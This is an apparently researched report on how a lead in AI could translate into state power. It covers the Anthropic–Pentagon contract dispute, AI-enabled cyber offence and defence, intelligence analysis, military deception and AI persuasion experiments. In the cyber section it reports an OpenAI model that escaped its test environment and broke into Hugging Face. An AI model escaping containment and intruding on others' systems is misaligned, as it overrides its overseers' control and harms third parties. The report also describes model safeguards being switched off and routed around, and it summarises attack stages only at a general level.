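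Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised concerns like Anthropic's and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. His January order covers every new AI contract, so companies that have signed since then have presumably agreed to allow all lawful uses. By September the military was using OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in classified work. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either, though he had a strong incentive to say the switch had gone well.

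A company can agree in its contract to all lawful uses of its model and still train the model to refuse certain requests. Under the appeals court's reading of the 2018 law, the Pentagon might treat those refusals as a supply-chain risk too. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between meeting the secretary's demands and being labelled a national security threat.

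### Forcing a company to help

Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them first. This would help a government that could not get enough computing time because private customers had bought it all. It is less clear that the Act could have settled the dispute with Anthropic. The regulations generally allow a supplier to reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or wants something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that it did not supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth never carried out his threat, so the courts did not have to decide.

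A government can also use the Act to find out what companies have. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on the most powerful models, and Trump cancelled the requirement in January 2025. Seizing a company outright would be much harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

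If the government won in court, it could force a company to hand over a finished model, but the model would soon be out of date. To keep its lead, the government would need the company's researchers to train the next one, and some might leave rather than do so.

Excluding a company puts pressure on it but doesn't force it to do any particular work. Anthropic gave evidence that the measures Lin struck down would have cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but the Pentagon also lost access to Claude. In July 2026 a defence bill in Congress included language that would stop the government from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

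### China's hold over its companies

Chinese AI companies are much less able to refuse the state. A 2017 law requires all organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and the Communist Party has committees inside many private companies. The government also encourages civilian companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces, under a policy called military-civil fusion. A Chinese company would probably not publicly reject the defence ministry's terms, sue the ministry and win.

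The Chinese military may not need to ask developers for access, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download. A military unit with suitable computers can run one without telling the developer. Foreign militaries can do the same, so these models give China no exclusive advantage.

Even with state control over companies, China's armed forces still need enough chips, secure networks, tests and trained officers. Open cooperation with the military can also hurt the companies. In January 2025 the United States put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on its export blacklist for helping to modernise China's military. A company that wants American chips or foreign customers therefore has a reason to avoid working with the military, or to hide that it does.

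### Depending on one supplier

Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the supplier might also have fallen behind. Wei and Shu propose a way to make military models replaceable. State-owned software would sit between the users and the companies' models. It would choose a model for each task, put the answers into a common format, apply the military's own rules and keep a record. A person would have to approve any important action. The military would also control when to change versions and have a fallback if a model became unavailable. They would judge the design by whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification, but they have not tried it in practice.

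Such software would not solve every problem with switching models. People who have used Claude for months know which of its answers to check. Kahn, a researcher quoted by Scientific American, worries that they will keep looking for Claude's mistakes when the new model makes different ones.

The government can also easily drop a supplier when other companies have equally good models, but a supplier that is far ahead is harder to replace because every alternative is worse. In April 2026, while the government was defending its ban on Anthropic in court, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos with Amodei, and the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use the model.

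Some people think companies should be able to limit what the state does with their models. Amodei argued in a January essay that democracies need firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent abuses by their own governments. A government has always needed many people to watch its whole population, and some of them might refuse or talk to the press. AI could do much of that work, so a restriction on the model may replace a check that used to come from employees. The American Civil Liberties Union, former judges, retired officers and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the appeals case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

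The appeals court's majority answered that the president and the defense secretary should weigh such risks. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, who could also loosen the company's limits whenever they became expensive. Congress could write limits that apply to every supplier. Without such a law, a company's refusal protects the public only while the government can't easily buy a comparable model elsewhere. The Pentagon needed about six months to move most of its classified work away from Claude. Unless other suppliers also refuse, a refusal like Anthropic's may only delay the uses it was meant to prevent.

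## Cyber attack and defence

A state with the leading model running on its own secure computers can use it for hacking almost at once, because cyber operations need no new factory and large states already employ people who know how to run them. Many researchers therefore expect hacking to be the quickest way to turn an AI lead into power. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, adds that hacking is a skill well suited to AI training, because a model can practise against itself and produce useful data in the process.

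### From a flaw to an effect

To attack a network, hackers need a way in, such as a software flaw or a stolen password. They then move to the machines they want to reach and stay there unnoticed until they are ready to act. They might copy files, corrupt data or shut systems down. AI can help at every stage, but the outcome still depends heavily on the target.

| Stage | What AI speeds up | What depends on the target |
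| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a flaw | Reading code, testing ideas, building a working attack | Which software it runs and how soon it installs fixes |
| Getting in | Trying many routes, writing convincing messages | What it connects to the internet and how it checks users |
| Holding access | Mapping the network, adapting tools | Whether anyone is watching, and how often it changes passwords and machines |
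| Causing an effect | Planning, handling many targets at once | Backups, manual controls and how its equipment behaves |

The early stages of a cyber attack used to take a lot of skilled work. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a 2017 study that found specialists needed about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack. The US National Academies list this among the tasks that AI can readily shorten, along with finding flaws and deceiving people.

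The later stages of a cyber attack are harder for AI to speed up. Hackers inside a power company's office network still have to find out which computers control which equipment, and what would happen if they switched a piece of equipment off. AI can read any manuals they find, but some answers can be learned only from the running system, and testing it may give the hackers away.

### The "splendid first cyber strike"

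Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, asked a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025 what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). He said AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a capability so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses that it allowed "a splendid first cyber strike". The phrase adapts a term from nuclear strategy, in which a splendid first strike destroys so many of the enemy's weapons that the enemy can't hit back effectively.

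Mitre presented this as a possibility to prepare for and did not describe how the strike would unfold. The strike would presumably have to disable the enemy's military networks, and perhaps its power and communications, at about the same time. The attacker would need hidden access to most of these systems beforehand, because the first failures would alert the defenders of the rest. The damage would also have to last long enough for the attacker to exploit it, for example by invading. The enemy could retaliate with any forces that still worked, above all its nuclear forces.

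### Why cyber weapons have mostly been tactical

Governments have talked for decades about strategic cyberattacks, which would have broad and lasting effects on a whole conflict. But Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that states have almost always used cyber weapons tactically. A tactical attack might blind a radar station during one air raid.

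Sulmeyer gives three reasons. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, and a commander can't build a plan around a weapon that may not work. Complicated secrecy rules can also keep campaign planners from knowing what tools exist. And attackers have had too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

He considers the shortage of experts the most important of these constraints and expects AI, especially agents that can pursue a goal with some independence, to relax it more than the others. He concludes that AI will significantly expand the strategic potential of cyber operations. A state that could once run a few dozen difficult operations might run thousands.

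Doing more operations helps with some aims much more than others. Suppose an attacker targets 100 vital systems and has a 95% chance of disabling each one, independently. It can expect to disable about 95, enough for severe disruption, but its chance of disabling all 100 is only about 0.6%. Even with a 99% chance per system, its chance of disabling them all is about 37%. These numbers are invented, and flaws in shared software could make many systems fail together. A state can accept some failures if it wants to slow an enemy down, but not if it wants to prevent any retaliation. Sulmeyer's first constraint, uncertainty about effects, is therefore still a serious problem for preventing retaliation, even if experts are no longer scarce.

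### What models could do by late 2026

AI's hacking ability grew quickly over 18 months. Just Security, citing the security firm Irregular, reports that leading models scored near zero on expert-level challenges until mid-2025 and 60% by late autumn. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks. No model could do any of these tasks before April 2025.

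Such tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six, according to The Decoder.

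AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results from a much harder range, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

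The test is better evidence of models' ability to get through a network than of their ability to stay hidden or cause harm. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had no security team to respond, no cloud systems and no real users. It was also smaller than most company networks, and a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design and thinks the newest models could possibly, perhaps probably, break into some British company networks, but that defenders could probably detect the attacks.

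All three models came out between July and November 2026, so a lead of a few months was enough to go from failing every attempt on this target to succeeding every time. The advantage may not last much longer than a few months. AISI's work suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are four to six months behind, and the NCSC expects them to reach a comparable level during 2027.

Hacking ability is also spreading to people with little skill. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an earlier test in which people were given hacking challenges, eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. Even technically trained participants found the challenges very hard. With Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's model write and run programs, people with no cyber expertise can now solve them all in under an hour.

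### Attacks and emergency fixes in autumn 2026

Real attacks have increased too. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were combining software designed for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One of these testing tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an October breach at the European Commission, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using it.

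These AI tools search more thoroughly than people do and learn immediately from failure, but the NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited. The attacks were easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Attackers didn't need the best models, so the rise in attacks shows more about how AI capabilities spread than about what a leader could do with them.

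Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reported that AI had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws had existed for years and allowed a stranger to run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP team released fixes on 21 October. According to Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, AI helped researchers turn the flaws into working attacks and helped defenders test the fixes, and might now help criminals find servers that lack them.

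OpenAI said that AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did, but defenders had only a short head start. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the fixes came out. Amazon recorded one four days before the fixes. Many operators took their websites offline as a precaution. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes them spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to check that it had installed.

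Defenders have been finding very many flaws. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive said that the team behind Linux, an operating system that many servers use, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. At that point experts had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

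### Obstacles to a disabling strike

Some important systems have an air gap, meaning no network connects them to the outside world. Weisiger argues that even AGI would have no reliable way across one. Attackers have crossed air gaps before. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges after apparently reaching them on infected USB drives. But someone had to bring a drive to the plant, and a state would struggle to arrange that at hundreds of sites on the same day.

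Redundancy limits the damage when an attack gets through. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran a wargame in which members of Congress defended the United States during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented operations played Beijing. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that the agent's first attack disrupted West Coast ports for about three to five days, while railways and airports kept working. As the Americans moved their defences, the agent turned to the logistics software and data that the military's contractors relied on.

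A delay of days could matter a great deal during a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. But it would only help forces already prepared to move, so the attacker would still need ships and soldiers. The result also depends on rules that CSIS chose. Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten kinds of target, and won a target by having three more tokens there than the other side.

An attacker can lose access to a system before using it, because the target may install a fix, change its passwords or replace a machine. But states can hold access for a long time. CSIS cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese-backed group with persistent access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems. Analysts judged this access to be preparation for a crisis. Once an attacker uses a hidden route, defenders can look for the same route elsewhere, so a second strike may be much weaker than the first.

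The effects of cyber attacks are also hard to predict. Russia had every reason to use all its cyber weapons against Ukraine, as Weisiger points out, but they never disabled Ukrainian society. Lohn considers the role of cyber operations in the invasion somewhat limited. Russia did not have the AI of late 2026, so this is weak evidence about what a better-equipped attacker could do. But it shows that a state can resist a capable attacker by repairing systems and working around the damage.

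### Whether AI favours attack or defence

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *Deception and Detection* (2026) that defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers. Attackers need creative deception, which AI does badly, while defenders need to recognise patterns, which it does well. His main example, in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, is an OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment in summer 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model took 17,600 actions within four days, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion quickly with the help of its own AI agents.

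The model did get in, however, and nobody had told it to be stealthy. Zero Energy weakens Maschmeyer's point about creativity, since the models invented routes the designers had not planned. His point about deception is still open because the range had nobody to deceive. He also wrote in Lawfare that no state had yet carried out a game-changing AI-powered attack, but a state preparing one would hide it.

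The RAND paper *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) treats cyber attack against cyber defence as one of four military competitions that AI could change. It suggests that the US military look for uses of AI that draw on cyber resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack. Developers could use AI to find flaws before they release software, and network owners could use it to watch for intruders at all hours. Lohn compares nine common arguments for each side and concludes that no single answer covers the whole field. For instance, defenders design and can observe their own networks, while attackers choose when to strike and need to succeed only once.

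AI looks likely to favour attackers in the near term, as the National Academies and David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expect. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's view that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, but a hospital can't let one experiment on the systems that keep patients alive. Maschmeyer agrees that attackers have an advantage while defenders are slow to adopt AI. He also warns that as defences improve, a state might put everything into one massive attack while it still can, at a high risk of losing control of the effects.

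The cost of AI may limit defenders less than the cost of repairs. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that defenders may be unable to afford the best AI across all their systems, while attackers can pick one part to target. But at $168 for a successful run on Zero Energy, many organisations could afford to attack their own networks every week. Fixing the flaws they found would usually cost far more, and some old equipment can't be fixed. The NCSC now wants organisations to install fixes on internet-facing systems within hours, and to disconnect those they can't maintain.

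Defenders in the leading country can't always use its best models either. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with Anthropic's models, the models' safeguards against hacking blocked the work, and the company had to use Chinese open-weight models instead.

A leader that wants to attack during this window also has to decide whether to report the software flaws it finds. Its own hospitals, banks and bases often run the same software as its rival's. If it keeps the flaws secret, its own systems stay exposed, and a rival four to six months behind may find them too. If it reports the flaws, its targets also get the fixes. It could try to repair only its own systems, but a fix that thousands of operators install is unlikely to stay secret, and anyone who obtains it can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

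## Intelligence on rivals

A state that has broken into a rival's network may gain more by secretly gathering information than by disabling systems. It could learn where the rival's forces are, what the rival's officers are planning and how much its factories produce. AI could help a lot with analyzing this information, because intelligence agencies collect far more material than their staff can look at.

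### From collection to decision

Intelligence officers describe their work as a cycle. Leaders ask a question, agencies collect material, analysts turn it into an answer, and the answer leads to new questions. Suppose a government wants to know whether a rival is about to invade a neighbour. Its satellites photograph railway yards, its listening stations record phone calls, and its hackers copy the order book of a company that makes field hospitals. Someone then has to translate the calls and pick out the few that matter. Next, analysts combine material from different sources into one picture, a step called fusion. An analyst might work out that a train in a photograph is carrying the tank unit whose commander was on the phone. Another analyst judges what the movement means, and a leader decides what to do.

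Intelligence agencies often collect more material than their staff have time to examine. An agency that recorded 100,000 hours of calls a day would need 12,500 people listening for eight hours each to hear everything once. AI can transcribe and translate all of it, and flag calls that nobody would have had time to hear. It can also sift through scattered evidence about a rival's economy, such as shipping records, job advertisements and satellite pictures of factories.

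AI helps less at the two ends of the intelligence cycle, collection and use. It can't analyse a conversation that nobody recorded, and a new satellite or a well-placed spy can take years to put in position. Once the analysis is done, leaders have limited time to read it and may not believe it. It may also fail to reach the people who need it. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that most of its future operations will take place with poor connections or none.

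Agencies also have to prepare for AI's mistakes. Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how the US Air Force could use AI to combine intelligence and track targets. They recommend building datasets carefully and teaching analysts to anticipate where a system will fail. They also warn that analysts may lose their skills as AI takes over the work, which would leave nobody able to check its output.

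A lead of a few months probably matters little for translation, which many models do well, and more for the difficult work of combining and analyzing intelligence from different sources. Rivals are already using AI for some of this work. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) write in *The Data Is the Target* that the US military used Maven for targeting decisions in the war with Iran, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own systems. Even Iran reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that American air power failed against Iran despite AI's help with targeting.

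### Locations, capabilities and intentions

A sensor can check where a tank is, though the answer may be out of date within minutes. AI helps most with questions about physical facts like this because it can quickly search images of a whole country.

Technical capabilities change more slowly but are harder to observe. A photograph can show a missile's size, but not its accuracy or how many missiles of that type would work. Stolen designs and test results can fill some of these gaps, and AI can help engineers interpret them. But even the rival may not know how well its weapons would perform in a future war.

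A rival's intentions are the hardest thing to learn. Its leader may tell only a few people. In 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, but the Japanese government never told its embassy in Washington about the plan to attack Pearl Harbor. Even a full record of what people told one another would not always show what they were going to do, because a leader may not have decided yet or may change course.

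Even someone who knows where all of an enemy's forces are can still misjudge what the enemy plans to do. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes a simulated battle in which software and a human staff worked on the same problem with nothing hidden from either. The opposing team tried nine feints, which are movements meant to mislead. The software identified four of them and the staff three. The sample is small and the software is old, so today's models might do much better. But a leader's next decision can depend on what the other side has yet to do, and earlier messages can't contain that information.

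### What the Allies gained from Enigma

Germany's armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic in the Second World War on Enigma machines. Polish mathematicians first broke the cipher in 1932, and from 1940 British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read a growing share of the traffic. In the second half of 1941 the British navy used the deciphered messages to steer convoys away from German submarines. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence, thought the codebreaking shortened the war by two to four years.

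The intelligence helped only when forces could act on it. In May 1941 the Allied commander on Crete had detailed warning of a German airborne invasion. His troops killed thousands of the attackers, but they were short of aircraft, heavy weapons and radios, and lost the island.

The messages were also a poor guide to some German intentions. Early in 1941 Berlin told General Erwin Rommel not to begin a major offensive in Libya before reinforcements arrived in May. The British expected him to wait, but he attacked in March. In December 1944 the Germans prepared their Ardennes offensive largely by telephone and courier, so the codebreakers had much less to read. The Allies still picked up some clues, but most of their intelligence officers explained them away because they thought Germany was too weak for a large attack.

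Using the intelligence could also give away where it came from. Before attacking supply ships in the Mediterranean, the British often sent an aircraft to fly within sight of the crews, so that the Germans and Italians would think it had found the ships. Hiding the source also made warnings to others less convincing. In April 1941 Winston Churchill told Stalin that German tank divisions were moving towards the Soviet border, but said the news came from a trusted agent. Stalin suspected that Britain was trying to draw him into the war.

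German inquiries repeatedly concluded that Enigma was safe. Even so, in February 1942 the navy gave its Atlantic submarines a version with a fourth wheel, and the British could not read their traffic for about ten months. A state that used AI to read a rival's communications could lose access just as suddenly. If the rival became suspicious, it could change its ciphers or go back to couriers, and better AI would be little help in reading letters carried by hand.

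### The case for a transparent battlefield

The Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz wrote that three quarters of the factors on which action in war is based lie in a fog of uncertainty (quoted in the Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day*). Many officers have expected computers to lift this fog. In 1996, the head of the US Air Force, Ronald Fogleman, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to track and target anything moving on the earth's surface (Lin 2025, *More Data Is Not the Answer*).

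That quarter-century has ended without it, but the argument has become stronger in some ways. There are now many more sensors, from radar satellites to cheap drones, as well as photographs on social media. A tank unit moves, refuels, talks by radio and gives off heat, and AI can combine faint traces of this activity that would mean nothing separately. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) quotes Christian Brose, head of strategy at the weapons company Anduril, who expects hiding to become far more difficult, if not impossible, in a world that is turning into "one giant sensor". Some analysts extend the argument to submarines and mobile nuclear missiles.

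Even Maurin (2026), who sells decoys, accepts a weaker version of this view. Drawing on his experience in Ukraine, he writes in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that concealment alone no longer protects troops who move. Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, also expects AI to make hiding harder, but concludes that camouflage, deception and decoys will therefore become more valuable.

### Why hiding could keep up

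Hiding versus finding is another of the four military competitions in RAND's January 2026 report. Burdette and colleagues doubt that AI will lift the fog of war, and they advise the US military to look for ways to use AI for deception. Their reasoning, as summarised in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, relies on what they call "fog of war machines", AI systems that plan deception across a whole force. Such a system could direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move real units while no satellite was overhead. It could also deliberately let the enemy see some real units.

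A deceiver has reason to show the enemy some true signals, because an enemy who knew that every signal was false could believe the opposite. *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024) shows mathematically that, in the extreme case it considers, a player gives away least by sending true signals half the time and false ones the other half, since the enemy then learns nothing from either. Decoys work best against an enemy who doesn't suspect them at all.

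The idea of a fog of war machine goes back to Geist and Blumenthal's *Military Deception* (2019). They argue that the hider starts with better information because it knows where its own forces are and can study them as closely as it likes, while the finder has only noisy and possibly false data. AI can also improve fakes automatically. In one method, a generator produces fake images while a second program tries to spot them, and each learns from the other's results. A military could imitate the radar or heat signature of a real launcher this way.

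A finder could train its AI to recognise the fakes, but it would need examples it knew were real. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that the hider could spoil these by adding signs of fakery to its genuine radio traffic. The hider could also try to confuse the finder, rather than give it a particular false belief, by arranging real equipment, decoys and signals so that they made no sense together.

The other part of the argument is that combining data from many sensors to track many targets is what computer scientists call NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. More data can rule out wrong answers, but it also requires more computation. Lin, reviewing a 2023 book by Geist, points out that this limit applies to the worst cases. Ordinary battlefields may be easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. That seems right, so the mathematics is a weaker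 obstacle than it first appears, though a clever hider would try to create the hard cases. Bad or missing data is the more serious problem, because faster computing cannot supply data that a sensor never collected.

Geist also co-wrote the RAND report with six others, so the 2019 article, the book and the report are not three independent assessments. But many people expect militaries to try to fool AI. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that China's army is training troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data into an opponent's systems.

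The war in Ukraine offers evidence for both sides. Maurin cites media reports that half the drones in Russian attacks were unarmed decoys, which carry a lens that makes them look like armed drones on radar. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Ukraine responded with interceptor drones that cost about $2,500, so it no longer has to use an expensive missile on a decoy. Maurin notes that an AI system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a fake signature it has encountered before. Although his company makes decoys, he calls the effect of new fake signatures on such systems a hypothesis.

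Deception can also help the side gathering intelligence. In January 2025, Maurin's unit near Pokrovsk did not know who held a trench, so he radioed for help, pretending to be in it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera picked up two Russian soldiers coming out to check.

### False alarms among decoys

Even a very accurate detector can give mostly false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose a state hides 20 mobile missile launchers among 980 decoys, and the other side's AI flags 95% of the launchers and 5% of the decoys. It flags 19 launchers and 49 decoys. The system classifies 95% of all the objects correctly, but only 28% of its alarms are real. An attacker would need at least 68 missiles to destroy the 19 launchers, and the launcher the AI missed would survive.

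The table shows how the result changes with a better detector, more decoys or a second sensor. All the numbers are invented.

| Search | Launchers flagged | Decoys flagged | Alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 980 decoys, 5% flagged by mistake | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 980 decoys, 1% flagged by mistake | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 4,900 decoys, 1% flagged by mistake | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 980 decoys, two independent sensors must agree (5% mistakes each) | 18 | 2 | 88% |

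A fivefold improvement in the detector more than doubles the share of alarms that are real, but the hider can cancel it by building five times as many decoys. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a convincing decoy costs. The last row is the best case for the finder and shows why fusion is attractive, but it assumes that the two sensors make unrelated mistakes. A decoy with both a heater and a radar reflector may fool a heat sensor and a radar together, and the second sensor then adds little. Requiring two sensors to agree also means missing one more launcher, and the launchers may move while the attacker takes its second look.

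A state with the best AI can use it on either side of this contest, but a trailing state may be able to hide well with weaker AI and many cheap decoys. The leader should therefore gain most against a rival that hasn't prepared to deceive it. If the rival has prepared, both states may be unsure how strong the other is. Geist and Blumenthal expect this to make countries more nervous, because each would have to suspect that even an honest attempt to build trust was staged. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports a similar warning from a leader of US special operations forces.

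## Persuasion and negotiation

A state that knows what a rival's leaders and voters want can also try to change what they want. Persuasion could be one of the fastest ways to turn an AI lead into political influence. It needs no factories, a model can hold millions of conversations at once, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week.

A state could use AI to try to win over the public in another country, for example before an election, or to bargain with other governments. Its leaders could take advice from AI, or it could try to mislead foreign leaders who do. If it had enough influence over an AI company, it could also shape the answers people get from the assistants they already use. Researchers have tested AI persuasion far more on ordinary people than on leaders or diplomats.

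### Experiments on the public

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting for about nine minutes. Models simply instructed to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Models instructed to use facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6 points. A month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

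Being ahead in AI may not help much with this kind of persuasion. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would change a user's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A rival with weaker models could use the same method.

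Tailoring the arguments to each user added less than a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Overall, about 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods were probably a side effect, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are no more compelling than the truth.

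People are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. The conversations shifted support by two or three points out of 100, which is more than political advertising usually achieves, and about a third of the shift remained a month later. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts vote to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than ten points, perhaps because fewer people had firm views.

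### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 people tested on political issues in the first two studies beat the AI's average.

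AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it, and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. AI may therefore have a smaller advantage in spoken conversation, where it can't deliver facts so quickly.

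In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A state therefore can't stockpile changes of opinion as it can drones, and has to persuade people shortly before a vote or keep talking to them.

AI can also get people to act, at least when the action is small. In the same project, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with seven pence for professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a short conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7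 points more likely in another. The models and methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

### From a conversation to a vote

These experiments paid people to talk to AI, whereas a real campaign first has to find people willing to do so. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, placed an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to chat with an AI. It reached 8,253 users and produced 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages. In their survey experiment on immigration, persuasion initially raised support for a policy by about 13 points, an effect that had shrunk to about 5 points five weeks later.

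The table applies these results to an imaginary country of ten million adults. The share who see the advertisement and the turnout are invented.

| Step | Assumption | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See the advertisement | Half of all adults | 5,000,000 |
| Have a real conversation | 73 in 8,253 | 44,200 |
| Change their minds at first | 13 in 100 | 5,750 |
| Still persuaded five weeks later | 5 in 100 | 2,210 |
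| Vote | 65% turnout | 1,440 |

The campaign gains 1,440 votes out of 6.5 million, or about 0.02%. Even this estimate is high, because it counts a changed opinion on one policy as a vote, and people who answer an advertisement may be less open to persuasion than paid survey participants.

But a very close election can be decided by fewer votes than that. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. A foreign state that wanted to use AI this way would have to guess which election would be that close, and its opponents could run campaigns of their own.

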